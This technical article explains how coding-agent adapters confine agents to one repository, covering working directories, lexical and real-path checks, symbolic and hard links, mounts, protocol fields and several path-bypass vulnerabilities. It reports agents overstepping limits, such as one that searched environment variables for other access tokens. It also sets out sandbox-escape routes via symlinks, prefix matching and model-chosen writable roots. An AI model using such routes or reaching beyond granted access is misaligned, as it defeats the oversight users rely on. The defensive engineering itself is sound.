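# Workspace containment for coding agents: real-path checks, Git identity binding and read-only sandboxes

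## What does an agent adapter have to contain?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on source code. A user describes a bug or a feature, and the agent reads files, edits them, and runs commands such as the test suite until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Many of these agents run on the developer's own machine. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that its local agents run without container isolation and have direct access to the system's resources.

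An agent adapter is the program between the agent and whatever hands it work, such as a code editor or an orchestrator that distributes tasks among several agents. The adapter starts the agent, passes it the task, and carries out or mediates the operations the agent requests. Usage of the term varies. The Agent Client Protocol, a public standard for messages between editors and agents, has only two roles, agent and client. Its *Communication Model* defines agents as programs that use generative AI to modify code autonomously, and clients as the interface to the user, which also controls access to resources. In ExMCP, a library for the Elixir programming language, an adapter supplies the command that launches an agent such as Claude Code or Codex CLI and translates between the protocol's messages and the agent's own format.

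An adapter that only translates does not confine the agent. The Agent Client Protocol does not confine it either, since its architecture overview assumes that the user trusts the model and that the editor gives the agent access to local files. The adapter therefore has to do the extra work of keeping the agent to one directory and one repository.

### One tool call, from request to disk

Suppose a repository named "orders" is in /work/orders, and the user wants the agent to fix a rounding error in the invoice totals.

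A language model only receives and returns text, so a surrounding program, the agent's runtime, does everything else, including opening files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for general-purpose assistants. The runtime sends the model a list of messages containing the runtime's instructions and the user's request. If the reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the list and sends the list back. The cycle ends when the model signals completion or the runtime reaches its step limit. Coding agents work in much the same way. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use this kind of sequential loop as their main control structure.

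For the rounding error, the model's reply might specify an edit tool, the path src/totals.py, the lines to replace and the new lines. The runtime joins the path to the working directory, which is where a process starts when it resolves relative paths, and gets /work/orders/src/totals.py. It passes this path to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open. The kernel starts at the root directory and looks up each component in turn, following any links, until it reaches a file. It then checks the file's permissions against the identity of the user running the process. If they allow writing, the kernel returns a handle. Nothing on disk changes until the runtime writes the new text through that handle.

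The kernel's permission check doesn't take the task into account, so the agent may write to every project under /work, just as the developer may. A narrower limit has to be applied to the text of the request, to the path, when the file is opened, or to the whole process.

### Names, files and repositories

On Unix-like systems, a file is separate from its name. The file system records each file's type, size, owner, permissions and data location in an inode. The inode number and the number of the device that holds the file together identify it, whatever its name. A directory is little more than a list that assigns names to inode numbers.

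A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path. When a program opens the link, the kernel normally continues at that path, which may be anywhere on the machine. A hard link is a second name for an existing inode. The two names have equal status, and a program that resolves the path finds no redirect to follow.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many of the exploits against deployed coding agents to cases where a check approves a name and a later step maps that name to a different object.

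Git is a version-control system that records a project's history as commits. A commit is a snapshot of all tracked files, with a message, an author and references to the commits before it. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its content, so different content gets a different identifier.

The .git directory at the top of a repository holds the commits, the branch names, a record of the current branch or commit, and the repository's configuration. Some configuration settings name programs that Git runs automatically. Commey points out that Git accepts any directory with a HEAD file, an objects directory and a refs directory, whatever its name.

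A linked worktree is an extra working directory for a repository, which lets a developer keep two branches open at once. Its .git is a file that points into the common directory, the Git directory that all worktrees of one repository share. A clone normally has its own complete .git directory.

An operating-system sandbox is a set of restrictions that the kernel applies to a process and every process it starts, so the agent's restrictions also apply to any test script or compiler it runs. However, according to the documentation for the code editor Zed, its sandbox applies only the restrictions the user asked for and relies on operating-system features that may contain bugs.

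Each neighbour of the "orders" repository can make a different kind of check give the wrong result.

| Path | What lies there | Relation to the task |
|---|---|---|
| /work/orders | The repository "orders" | The assigned directory |
| /work/orders/shared | A symbolic link to /work/billing | The name lies inside, the target outside |
| /work/orders-old | A leftover directory | Outside, though its path begins with the same twelve characters |
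| /work/billing | Another project | Outside |
| /work/orders-copy | A second clone of "orders" | The same history, with a separate .git directory |
| /work/orders-fix | A linked worktree of "orders" | The same repository, with different files open |

The two clones may not be fully separate. When a developer clones from a local path, Git by default hard-links the stored objects to save space, so some files under /work/orders/.git and /work/orders-copy/.git may share inodes.

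### Where, on what, and with which operations

The requirement to keep an agent inside its repository has three parts. The first is the workspace, the directory tree in which the agent may work, in this case /work/orders. The second is the subject, the one repository at one revision that it may act on. The third is the set of operations it may perform, which determines whether it may read files, write them or execute programs.

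Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose a configuration error starts the agent in /work/orders-copy. Every edit stays within the directory that the adapter configured and the tests pass, but the fix lands in a clone from which nobody will publish it. Even with the correct path, the agent will work on the wrong revision if the developer switches /work/orders to another branch after the task is assigned but before the agent starts.

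Checking only the repository can accept the wrong worktree. The worktree /work/orders-fix belongs to "orders" and shares its commits, so it would pass, even though its files may still hold someone else's half-finished repair.

The operations an agent may perform are also independent of where it works and on what subject. An agent asked to review "orders" might reformat forty files in it, all in the right place and on the right subject. An agent that cannot write at all can still follow "shared" and copy the billing project's credentials into its answer.

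Execution is harder to contain than the other operations, because a program can do whatever its process is permitted to do. Rombaut found that every agent whose model chooses its own tools had four kinds of capability: reading, searching, editing and executing. The number of tools has little to do with what they permit. Moatless Tools, a research agent, defines 37 actions, while mini-swe-agent covers all four kinds with a single tool that runs shell commands. The search phase of AutoCodeRover, another research agent, has eight tools that can only search and read, so its tool list is enough to determine which operations are possible. When the list includes a shell, an agent may still be able to edit files without an edit tool.

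An adapter can set a working directory, resolve real paths, bind the session to a Git identity or run the agent in a read-only sandbox. No single approach is enough to answer all three questions.

### Four sources of trouble

The most ordinary cause is an honest mistake, where the agent has the right goal but misunderstands its surroundings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that treats a shared resource as a test resource, or someone else's branch as its own. In /work, such an agent might edit /work/orders-old because a search found a file with the expected name there.

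A model may also go beyond what it was authorised to do in order to finish its task. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and keeps an internal log of cases. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. An agent that fixed a failing test in "orders" by changing the code in /work/billing would be another case, even if the change were correct, because nobody authorised it.

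Another threat is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Commey assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls the model, the agent's runtime and any code the agent writes or runs.

An attacker can also plant misleading links or Git configuration in the repository before the session starts, and an agent may then do damage while following the user's instructions exactly. Commey reports that six coding assistants wrote through a project file that was a symbolic link to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval dialogs showed the name of the link, so a careful user would have approved the write.

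Anthropic's list of four causes does not include a repository prepared by an attacker. It does include a model that pursues a goal of its own, which the company had not seen in practice when it published the post. The adapter refuses any request for a path outside the workspace, whatever the motive, but the cause affects how much the check must withstand. A path that results from an honest mistake is usually obviously wrong, and comparing text may be enough to catch it. An attacker can choose a path that looks right and can change what it leads to after the check.

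An adapter can't leave all this to supervision. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many approve without much reading. Its auto mode replaces most prompts with a second model that judges whether the user authorised an action. That model let through 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions, a small sample but a worrying rate. Edits inside the project directory skip this check, on the reasoning that the user can review them through version control. The design is sensible for routine work, but it depends heavily on correctly determining whether an edit is inside the directory.

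### File tools and commands

A call to one of the agent's built-in file tools contains an operation and a path. An adapter that mediates the call can check both before the call runs. GitLab, for instance, limits its agents' file operations to the project's Git repository, excludes files covered by the project's ignore rules, and accepts symbolic links only if they point to files inside the repository.

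When an agent asks to run the test suite, the adapter receives only the test runner's name and arguments. The test runner and any programs it starts then open files through their own requests to the kernel, which don't pass through the adapter. Rules about command text have the same limit, and Anthropic notes in its documentation that a deny rule in Claude Code matches the command as written. For similar reasons, Microsoft advises users of its code editor, VS Code, to inspect changes made through terminal commands and external tools as well as those that an edit tool lists.

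Agents vary widely in how they isolate the commands they run. In the versions that Rombaut examined, Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode ran them in the local shell with no isolation. Five agents used Docker containers, and Codex CLI used the sandboxes built into macOS and Linux.

An adapter controls even file tools only if the agent routes them through it. Version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol let an agent ask the editor to read a file, write one or run a command. This would have let the editor check those requests, but few agents used these methods. A bug report on the Cursor editor's forum, *ACP: honor clientCapabilities.fs for file delegation*, documents one case in which the client advertised its read method and the agent read the file directly from disk. Version 2 drops these methods. benbrandt, who proposed removing them, cites the low adoption and adds that many agents are moving toward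 their own sandboxing. Adapters will encounter both versions for some time, since agents and clients that support only version 1 will remain common, according to the protocol's migration guide.

Checks inside the agent are a weak substitute for limits on its process. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent's runtime to an operating-system kernel because it determines which of the model's requests are carried out. But in all four assistants they tested, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed untrusted input, so an attacker who takes over one also controls the other. An adapter can give the agent file tools and check every call to them, but the agent can still open files without them. Limits on the agent's process apply whether or not it uses those tools, and they also cover the commands it starts.

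## What does setting the working directory restrict?

Setting the working directory determines only where relative paths start. If an adapter launches the agent in /work/orders, src/totals.py refers to /work/orders/src/totals.py, but the agent keeps all of the developer's permissions.

The kernel looks up an absolute path such as /work/billing/rates.py from the root directory, ignoring the working directory. It looks up ../billing/rates.py from the working directory, /work/orders, but ".." means the parent directory, so the lookup goes up to /work and down into the billing project.

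A process can also change its working directory at any time. If the agent's shell moves to /work/orders-copy, the next command that opens src/totals.py opens the file in the second clone. This is hard to spot in a log because the command has the same text as a correct one.

Child processes inherit the working directory but can leave it. A test runner that the agent starts in /work/orders may launch a helper somewhere else or open files in the developer's home directory. OpenAI, the maker of Codex CLI, notes in its account of the Windows sandbox that sandbox restrictions, by contrast, apply to every descendant process.

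An adapter should still set the working directory, which takes one argument at launch and adds no delay afterwards. Relative paths in tool calls, searches with no specified directory and test runners looking for their configuration then use the assigned repository unless something redirects them. Git also starts looking for a repository in the working directory, then moves up through its parents. Setting the directory therefore prevents many accidental mistakes, but it doesn't stop a model that follows injected instructions and requests an absolute path.

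The adapter must set the directory explicitly. Codex CLI used to run each session in its own process's directory, which goes wrong when Codex runs as a server and the user wants to work elsewhere. *feat: make cwd a required field of Config*, a source code change, made the directory required for every session and added a command-line option to set it. Its developer also suspected that the tool for applying patches still ignored the directory named in a request. Such a bug can make the shell and the patch tool resolve src/totals.py to different files.

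### What the protocols require

When an editor opens a session under the Agent Client Protocol, it sends the agent a working directory in a field called cwd. The protocol's *Session Setup* requires cwd to be an absolute path, to apply regardless of where the agent's process started, to be the base for relative paths, and to belong to the session's root set, the list of directories that the session covers. It also states that the root set "SHOULD serve as a boundary for tool operations on the file system", but SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. An agent can therefore meet every requirement on cwd and still write outside the root set. Version 2 of the protocol keeps the same wording.

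Since 1 June 2026, the Agent Client Protocol (2026) has included a stable field, additionalDirectories, that lets a client add more roots as absolute paths. A client may send it only to agents that advertise support. If the invoice code depended on a library in /work/tax-rules, the editor could add that directory, and relative paths would still start only in /work/orders. Under the proposal behind the field, egor-baranov's *Additional Workspace Roots for Session Lifecycle Requests*, a file is in scope if its resolved path lies within at least one root. Being in scope doesn't make the file writable, and the protocol has no way to mark one root as read-only and another as writable.

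Under the proposal, a client that resumes a session MUST send the whole list of roots again, and the agent MUST NOT restore stored roots that the new request leaves out. Otherwise the agent could regain access to /work/tax-rules even though the current request doesn't ask for it. An agent that cannot grant one of the roots MUST reject the request, because if it silently continued with a shorter list, the client and the agent would be using different definitions of the workspace.

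Who must enforce the boundary depends on which program opens the files. A client that opens them on the agent's behalf MUST check each request against the root set. If the agent has direct access to the disk, the field "is not, by itself, a sandbox", as egor-baranov writes, and a client that needs the boundary enforced SHOULD apply an operating-system or runtime sandbox. Version 2 drops the file methods, so the mandatory check applies to little there. A version 2 adapter that relies on the protocol alone tells the agent where to work but does not enforce the boundary.

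The Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to servers offering tools and data, had a similar feature called roots. A client could give a server a list of directories that the client considered relevant, which the server could use to focus its work. The specification describes roots as informational guidance that the protocol does not enforce. Servers SHOULD respect the list, but an adapter has no guarantee that they will.

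The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July 2026 deprecated roots. They will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt them. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) cited low adoption and vague semantics, and pointed out that tool parameters or server configuration can supply the same directories more explicitly. He also saw a small security gain, because a server can learn something about the client's disk layout from a list of roots.

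Existing servers may break before the twelve months are over, because the new version no longer lets a server send requests to the client. A server must instead ask about roots in its reply to a tool call, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol library for Python, a server that still uses the old kind of request on a new session gets a warning and then an error. An adapter that passes its workspace to a file server through roots should move that setting into the server's own configuration, where the server can at least apply it to every request.

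### Checking the text of a path

An adapter that sees a file request before it runs can compare the path with the workspace. The cheapest way is a lexical check, which looks only at the text of the path and never consults the disk. It joins the request to the working directory, normalises the result by working out each "." and "..", and compares what is left with the root. For Unix-style paths:

```
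components(path):
    result = empty list
    for part in split(path, "/"):
        if part is "" or ".":   ignore it
        else if part is "..":   drop the last item of result, if any
        else:                   append part to result
    return result

is_inside(root, cwd, request):
    if request starts with "/":   full = request
    else:                         full = cwd + "/" + request
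    r = components(root)
    p = components(full)
    return length(p) >= length(r)
           and the first length(r) items of p equal r
```

Joining the request ../billing/rates.py to the root /work/orders gives /work/orders/../billing/rates.py. Normalising this path removes "orders" and "..", leaving /work/billing/rates.py. The check then compares the path with the root component by component, and refuses the request because the second component is "billing" instead of "orders".

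The comparison should come after normalisation, because until then the joined path still begins with /work/orders/ and the comparison would accept it. An empty root setting, or a root of "/", produces an empty list of components. Every path begins with an empty list, so the comparison would accept any path on the machine. An adapter that finds no root in its configuration should refuse to start.

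Many programs have checked whether the full path string starts with the root string. This test accepts /work/orders-old/src/totals.py, a file in the leftover directory, because its path starts with /work/orders. Comparing the paths component by component fixes the error, because "orders-old" and "orders" are different names. Adding a slash to the end of the root before comparing the strings also works, provided that both paths are already normalised and the program accepts the root itself as a special case.

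This error is more serious than it looks because developers tend to name a backup, clone or worktree after the original. In /work, the plain prefix test correctly refuses billing but wrongly accepts orders-old, orders-copy and orders-fix. These are the directories most likely to contain their own src/totals.py, and an edit to the wrong copy would succeed without any error message.

The Model Context Protocol project's reference file server had this flaw until the summer of 2025. The server gives agents access to files in a list of allowed directories. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), it could also give them access to files elsewhere if the path began with the same text as an allowed directory. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the problem, and GitLab rates its severity 9.6 out of 10. Both GitLab and OSV list version 2025.7.1 as fixed, but OSV's *Model Context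 Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass* (2025) also lists 0.6.4.

Claude Code had the same error. MITRE's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025) attributes it to prefix matching in versions before 0.2.111, which let the agent reach files outside its working directory. An attack required untrusted content in the model's context and a directory whose name began with the working directory's name, or the ability to create one. A developer who keeps old copies of a project next to the original already has such a directory. The record rates the flaw 7.7 and notes no known exploitation.

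Even a correct lexical check accepts /work/orders/shared/rates.py, although "shared" is a symbolic link to the billing project, and better string handling can't fix this. Beber also reported this weakness in the file server, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025). In egor-baranov's proposal, containment checks MUST NOT rely solely on lexical normalisation.

### When the model chose the boundary

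The prefix errors came from a faulty comparison against the correct root. Codex CLI had the opposite problem in 2025, when the operating system enforced the boundary but the model could choose where it was.

Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox that permits writing only in certain directories, called writable roots. The model can choose the directory a command runs in, which is useful in a large repository where some tests only work from their own subdirectory. Bolin (2025), in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/linux-sandbox*, explains that the functions for macOS and Linux each took a single current working directory (cwd) where they needed two independent ones. Miggo's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), an automated analysis that agrees with Bolin's note, reports that Codex started the command in the model's chosen directory and also passed that directory to the function that worked out the writable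 roots.

Suppose a user starts a session in /work/orders and the model outputs a command to run a code formatter in /work/billing. An affected version would build a sandbox with /work/billing as its writable root, so the formatter could rewrite the billing project even with the sandbox working. This could happen without an attacker, since the model might output such a command while trying to finish its task. An attacker who controlled the model's output could name a directory much higher in the tree and make everything below it writable.

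The flaw affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0. According to *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* in the United States' National Vulnerability Database, it allowed arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permissions. The sandbox still blocked network access. The entry rates the severity 8.6 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) includes an assessment dated 23 September 2025 that records no exploitation.

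Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the problem, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025). Bolin committed the fix on 18 September 2025, and the advisory followed a day later. Codex CLI 0.39.0 separates the directory where a command starts, which the model may still choose, from the directory that determines the sandbox policy. Codex derives the second from the canonical path of the directory where the user started the session. With this fix, the formatter could still start in /work/billing, but the sandbox would block it from writing there. Bolin also added a test to check that the sandbox distinguishes between the two directories. Users of the editor extension needed version 0.4.12 to get the fix.

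NVD lists the weakness as improper input validation, which fits only loosely, because /work/billing was a well-formed path and a reasonable place to start a read-only command. Codex could have stopped the escape by rejecting any directory outside the session's own, but that would also have blocked harmless commands. A smaller fault would have remained, too. A build started in /work/orders/tests would have had that directory as its writable root, and could have failed when it tried to write its output at the top of the repository. Separating the working directory from the writable root solves both problems.

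### Who may set the boundary

A confined agent must not choose its own boundary, so is_inside takes root and cwd as separate arguments. The model may supply the request, and perhaps the cwd, but the root has to come from a record that the adapter made before the agent started, based on the user's choice or the orchestrator's assignment. If an adapter filled in both arguments from the model's cwd, any relative path without ".." would pass, whatever directory the model had named.

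As a program grows, new code can break this rule again. In a later change to Codex, recorded in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/linux-sandbox*, viyatb-oai had to make one route for running commands derive its policy from the sandbox's root directory instead of the directory in the request. The commit log mirrored in git.halfakop.ru's *Commit Graph* shows that in April 2026 Bolin removed the symbol for the current directory from Codex's experimental permission settings. The settings also had a symbol for the project's roots, and having both made it unclear which directory a permission referred to. The code still treated the active working directory as the project's only root, and Bolin left the full separation for later work. OpenAI's current documentation, *Permissions*, describes profiles that can limit edits to selected workspace roots.

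The user may still move the boundary during a session. According to the practitioner's guide *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026), users have been able to type a command that changes both the session's directory and its writable root since August 2026. This is compatible with the rule, but it can leave an adapter's records out of date. If the orchestrator assigned /work/orders and the user then moves the session to /work/billing, the adapter should treat the move as a new assignment or stop the task.

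Codex can read a list of writable roots from a configuration file in the project's .codex directory, so an agent that could edit the file could choose the boundary for its next session. Bolin's notes describe a default that protects .codex from writing, and Codex requires approval even to create the directory for the first time. These protections don't help if an attacker put the file in the repository before the session began, so an adapter should keep its own record of the root outside the workspace and give that record priority over anything it finds inside.

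## How does a real-path check work, and what does it miss?

A real-path check looks up where a path leads on disk, then compares that location with the workspace. The system follows every symbolic link and resolves every "." and ".." to produce an absolute path, called the real path. Most programming languages provide a function for this, usually named realpath or canonicalize. The check then compares paths component by component, as a correct lexical check does.

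Developers can easily call the wrong function when writing a real-path check. In Node.js, which many file servers for agents run on, path.resolve only normalises the text of a path, although its name suggests that it follows links. According to Miggo, the file server fast-filesystem-mcp relied on it up to version 3.4.0, so a link inside an allowed directory could lead outside that directory. Amolith and Shelley, in *Guard against symlink escape in workspace sandboxing*, corrected the same mistake in another agent's file tools. They kept the text comparison as a quick first test and added a comparison of real paths after it.

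### The algorithm

The adapter resolves the root once, when the session starts, and runs the rest for each request:

```
start_session(assigned):
    root = real_path(assigned)
    if that failed, or root is "/" or not a directory:   do not start

check(root, cwd, request):
    if request starts with "/":   path = request
    else:                         path = cwd + "/" + request

    missing = empty list
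    while path has no entry on disk:     (a broken link is an entry)
        name = last component of path
        if name is "..":   refuse
        add name to the front of missing
        remove the last component from path

    real = real_path(path)
    append the names in missing to real

    if the first components of real equal those of root:   return real
    else:   refuse

    on any error other than "no such entry":   refuse
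```

The loop is there for files the agent is about to create, because realpath normally fails on a path that doesn't exist. The adapter goes back to the nearest existing ancestor, resolves that, and appends the remaining names. None of these names can be a link, since nothing exists there. ".." isn't allowed among them, because the kernel can't go up from a directory that doesn't exist, so the adapter would have to guess the result from the text. Commey's macOS prototype, in which a broker handles every file request from a confined agent, follows the same rule.

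Suppose the agent wants to save a summary as shared/report.txt, which doesn't exist yet. The loop finds no entry at /work/orders/shared/report.txt, so it sets "report.txt" aside and moves up to /work/orders/shared, which is a link to /work/billing. Resolving the link and restoring the file name gives /work/billing/report.txt. The second component of that path is "billing", but the root's is "orders", so the adapter refuses. A lexical check would have compared /work/orders/shared/report.txt with the root and accepted it.

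The same algorithm gives these results for other requests:

| Request | Lexical check | Where the path leads | Real-path check |
|---|---|---|---|
| src/totals.py | Accepts | /work/orders/src/totals.py | Accepts |
| docs/2026/notes.md (no directory "2026" yet) | Accepts | /work/orders/docs/2026/notes.md | Accepts |
| shared/report.txt | Accepts | /work/billing/report.txt | Refuses |
| shared/../src/totals.py | Accepts | /work/src/totals.py | Refuses |
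| new/../src/totals.py (no directory "new") | Accepts | Nowhere, since the kernel cannot pass "new" | Refuses |

When the kernel resolves shared/../src/totals.py, it follows "shared" into the billing project and then goes up to /work, so it looks for /work/src/totals.py. Normalising the text cancels "shared" and ".." and leaves src/totals.py, which looks harmless. An adapter that checks the normalised path but opens the agent's original string may open a file it never checked.

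Opening the path that the check returned avoids this. *orcs_runtime/sandbox.rs*, a Rust sandbox module, returns the resolved path so callers never follow an unresolved link. According to its documentation, someone could still replace a directory with a link after the check but before the open.

Some programs rewrite a path outside the workspace instead of refusing it. *agent-sdk-tools*, a Rust library for building agents, moves such a path back under the root, so /work/billing/rates.py would become /work/orders/work/billing/rates.py. This keeps the write inside the workspace, but the agent gets a success message even though the file is in an unintended place. A refusal is easier to debug, and the model can respond to it.

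### When resolution fails

A call to realpath can fail because the process lacks permission, because symbolic links form a loop, or because nothing exists at the path. The check can safely continue only in the last case.

The Model Context Protocol's reference file server had a flaw in how it handled symbolic links, CVE-2025-53109, separate from the prefix error. According to Wiz's vulnerability database, the server called realpath, but the code that handled a failed call could let the request through. A reviewer who read only the code for successful calls would have missed the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025) classifies it as link following and shows GitHub's severity rating of 7.3 out of 10, while Wiz's entry gives 8.4. NVD lists 0.6.4 as a fixed version and GitLab lists 0.6.3, but both also list 2025.7.1, so that version is safer to require.

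The loop can also treat a broken link, one whose target doesn't exist, as a missing file, because the usual library call for testing whether a path exists follows links. The loop would then step over the link, resolve the parent directory inside the workspace and accept the path. When the agent writes the file, the kernel can follow the link and create the file outside the workspace. The loop needs a call that examines the directory entry itself, such as lstat.

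*boundary.ts*, part of a file-system tool on LM Studio's website, checks every component of a path with lstat. It reports broken links, loops and other failures as separate errors, and refuses the path in every case. It also refuses links that stay inside the workspace, which is probably too strict for an adapter that has to handle arbitrary repositories, since many use internal links legitimately. Amolith and Shelley allow a link if its target is inside the workspace, and their tests cover targets both inside and outside it.

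### Searches and listings

Checking only the starting directory of a recursive search is not enough, because any file the search opens below it may lie behind a link. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, described a file server that refused to read a file through a link leading outside the workspace but returned the same file's text in a search. The server had checked the starting directory and then followed links below it.

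Eve, who signs as an automated security researcher, built the server and observed both results. The maintainer had not replied when the report appeared, only a day after the first notice.

The adapter should resolve and compare every entry that a search or listing reaches. Eve found that the Model Context Protocol's reference server and two other file servers now do this. A simpler approach is to never follow symbolic links during a search, which is the default in the search tool ripgrep.

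### When the workspace itself is behind a link

The check can also wrongly refuse access to files in the agent's own repository. Suppose /work/orders is a link to /data/repos/orders on a larger disk. An adapter that resolves each requested path but not the root would refuse every file, because /data/repos/orders/src/totals.py doesn't begin with /work/orders. Developers on macOS tend to run into this when they first write tests that use /tmp, which is a link to /private/tmp.

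Resolving the root as well fixes the error. The adapter should do this once and keep the result. *agent-sdk-tools* resolves the root for each request, so redirecting a link in the root's path during a session would also move the boundary. *boundary.ts* rejects a root that is itself a link, which is safe but doesn't help a developer whose repository is on the larger disk.

The sandbox has to use the resolved path too. On Linux, Codex CLI uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the file system by attaching, or mounting, directories at chosen paths. Codex mounted the workspace at its real path, but a command could inherit a working directory whose path contained a symbolic link. That path didn't exist inside the sandbox, so commands could fail in a legitimate workspace. In March 2026, viyatb-oai (2026, *fix*) changed Codex to start the command in the resolved directory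 whenever the two paths differ. This gave the command no extra access, because Codex already based permissions on real paths.

This fix was incomplete. In April, *fix(permissions): fix symlinked writable roots in sandbox permissions* (viyatb-oai, 2026) traced further failures to Codex resolving some paths too early. Its policy contained real paths, but the sandboxed process used paths containing symlinks, so both the shell and the patch tool failed in writable roots behind symlinks. Codex now keeps the original path in its policy and uses the real target for the mount. The change lists six bug reports it should resolve.

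An adapter should likewise store both paths. It needs the real path to decide whether a file is inside the workspace, and it needs the user's own path because that may be the only one the agent and its commands recognise.

### Hard links

If /work/orders/notes.txt is a hard link to a file in the billing project, its real path is still /work/orders/notes.txt, and the check accepts it. However, the inode records how many names the file has. A count above one means the file has another name on the same file system, possibly outside the workspace, but the count doesn't show where.

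Commey's prototype requires approval before an agent reads a regular file with more than one name. When the agent writes, the prototype creates a temporary file and renames it over the one being edited. The other name still refers to the old content, so the edit doesn't spread to the billing project.

Checking the link count causes false alarms. Git's stored objects often have several names after a local clone, and some package managers hard-link a project's dependencies from a store that all projects share. An adapter can reasonably exempt reads of those directories, but not in-place edits, which could change a dependency for every project that uses it.

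Git doesn't record hard links, so an ordinary clone of a remote repository can't create one, though it can create a symbolic link. A hard link has to come from a local program or an unpacked archive. Hard links are therefore a smaller risk at the start of a session, but any command the agent runs may create one.

### Case, Unicode and Windows names

Letter case matters mainly for rules about particular files, such as one that protects .env. The default macOS file system ignores case, so .ENV opens the same file. For an existing file, realpath on macOS returns the stored spelling, so the rule still matches.

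A real-path check can't look up the stored spelling of a file that doesn't exist yet. Commey found that a write to .VSCODE/tasks.json matched no rule in the prototype, although the editor would later open that file as .vscode/tasks.json. The prototype now ignores case when it matches rules.

The containment comparison should not ignore case. On a file system that distinguishes case, /work/Orders and /work/orders are different directories, and an agent confined to one would gain access to the other. An adapter should compare exactly where a match grants access, and ignore case where a match leads to a refusal or a prompt. If it then misjudges whether the file system distinguishes case, the usual result is an unnecessary refusal.

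In Unicode, a letter such as "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a combining accent. macOS treats the two spellings as the same file name, while most Linux file systems treat them as different names. Before matching a path against a rule that protects a file, the adapter should convert both to one standard form, such as NFC.

The adapter can check containment without relying on how paths are spelled by comparing device and inode numbers. It starts at the directory that holds the file, or at the nearest existing ancestor if that directory doesn't exist, and moves up one parent at a time. The file is inside the workspace if the adapter reaches a directory whose numbers match the workspace root's, and outside if it reaches the top of the file system without finding a match.

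Windows has junctions, which redirect one directory to another much as symbolic links do, but some library functions that test for symbolic links don't report junctions. Windows can also give a file or directory a second, short name for old programs, so `orders-old` may also be available as `ORDERS~1`. A rule that protects a directory by its long name will not match the short one.

A checker can solve both problems by opening the file, or its nearest existing ancestor, and getting the final path from the open handle. On Windows, GetFinalPathNameByHandle normally returns a path with junctions followed and short names expanded.

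### Mount points

An administrator can mount /work/billing at /work/orders/vendor. The real path of every file there still begins with /work/orders, so a real-path check accepts it. Comparing the inode numbers of the parent directories with that of the workspace root doesn't help either, because those directories still lead up to that root.

If the mounted directory is on another disk, its device number differs from the root's. A bind mount, which attaches a directory already available elsewhere on the machine, may have the same device number as the root. The adapter therefore has to read the system's list of mounts at the start and refuse any below the root that its configuration doesn't name. On Linux it can also open files with openat2, a system call with an option to refuse paths that cross a mount point.

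A repository cannot contain a mount, and creating one on the host normally requires administrator rights. Unexpected mounts are more likely to come from a container's configuration than from an attacker.

### What an approval dialog has to show

Many assistants ask for approval before they write to a file, but this helps only if the dialog shows the right file. Wiz's *GhostApproval* (July 2026) is the original report on the six assistants that wrote through linked project files. In several cases, the model's reasoning had identified the real target, but the dialog showed the user only the link's name.

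| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Rejected the report, though later versions show a warning |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A dialog with the link's name | Fixed in May 2026 |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
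| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report, with no further update |
| Augment | No request for approval | Acknowledged the report, with no further update |

Only three of the six assistants asked about the link before writing, so Commey's summary that all six showed the link's name in their approval dialogs is too broad. Augment also read files outside the project through links without asking.

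Anthropic told Wiz that the case was outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the directory at the start of the session and then approved the edit. Wiz objects that users cannot give informed consent if the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz has the better argument, because a developer who trusts /work/orders has judged that directory, and the link leads somewhere else.

Wiz found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. It is unclear when this behavior began. Anthropic says the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

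A dialog must show the resolved target before the write, because an undo button comes too late if another program has already read the changed file. An adapter that runs the real-path check already has the correct path, so showing it takes little extra work. If the adapter permits exceptions outside the workspace, the dialog should mark them clearly.

Links inside the workspace can mislead a reviewer too. If config.txt is a link to .env, Commey's prototype shows the reviewer a request to read config.txt as a read of .env. When Commey applied the prototype's rules to the requested name instead of the resolved file, five more of the 74 test attacks succeeded. In one, a link with a harmless name gave access to a protected file without approval.

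### Paths that the adapter never receives

If one of the project's tests reads shared/rates.py, the kernel follows the link into the billing project. As with any command, the adapter receives only the test runner's name and arguments, so it has no path to resolve.

Searching the command's arguments for paths wouldn't solve this, because the path is in the test's source code. A program can also read a path from a configuration file or build one while running. The agent may even have written the test, through an edit to src or tests that passed every check.

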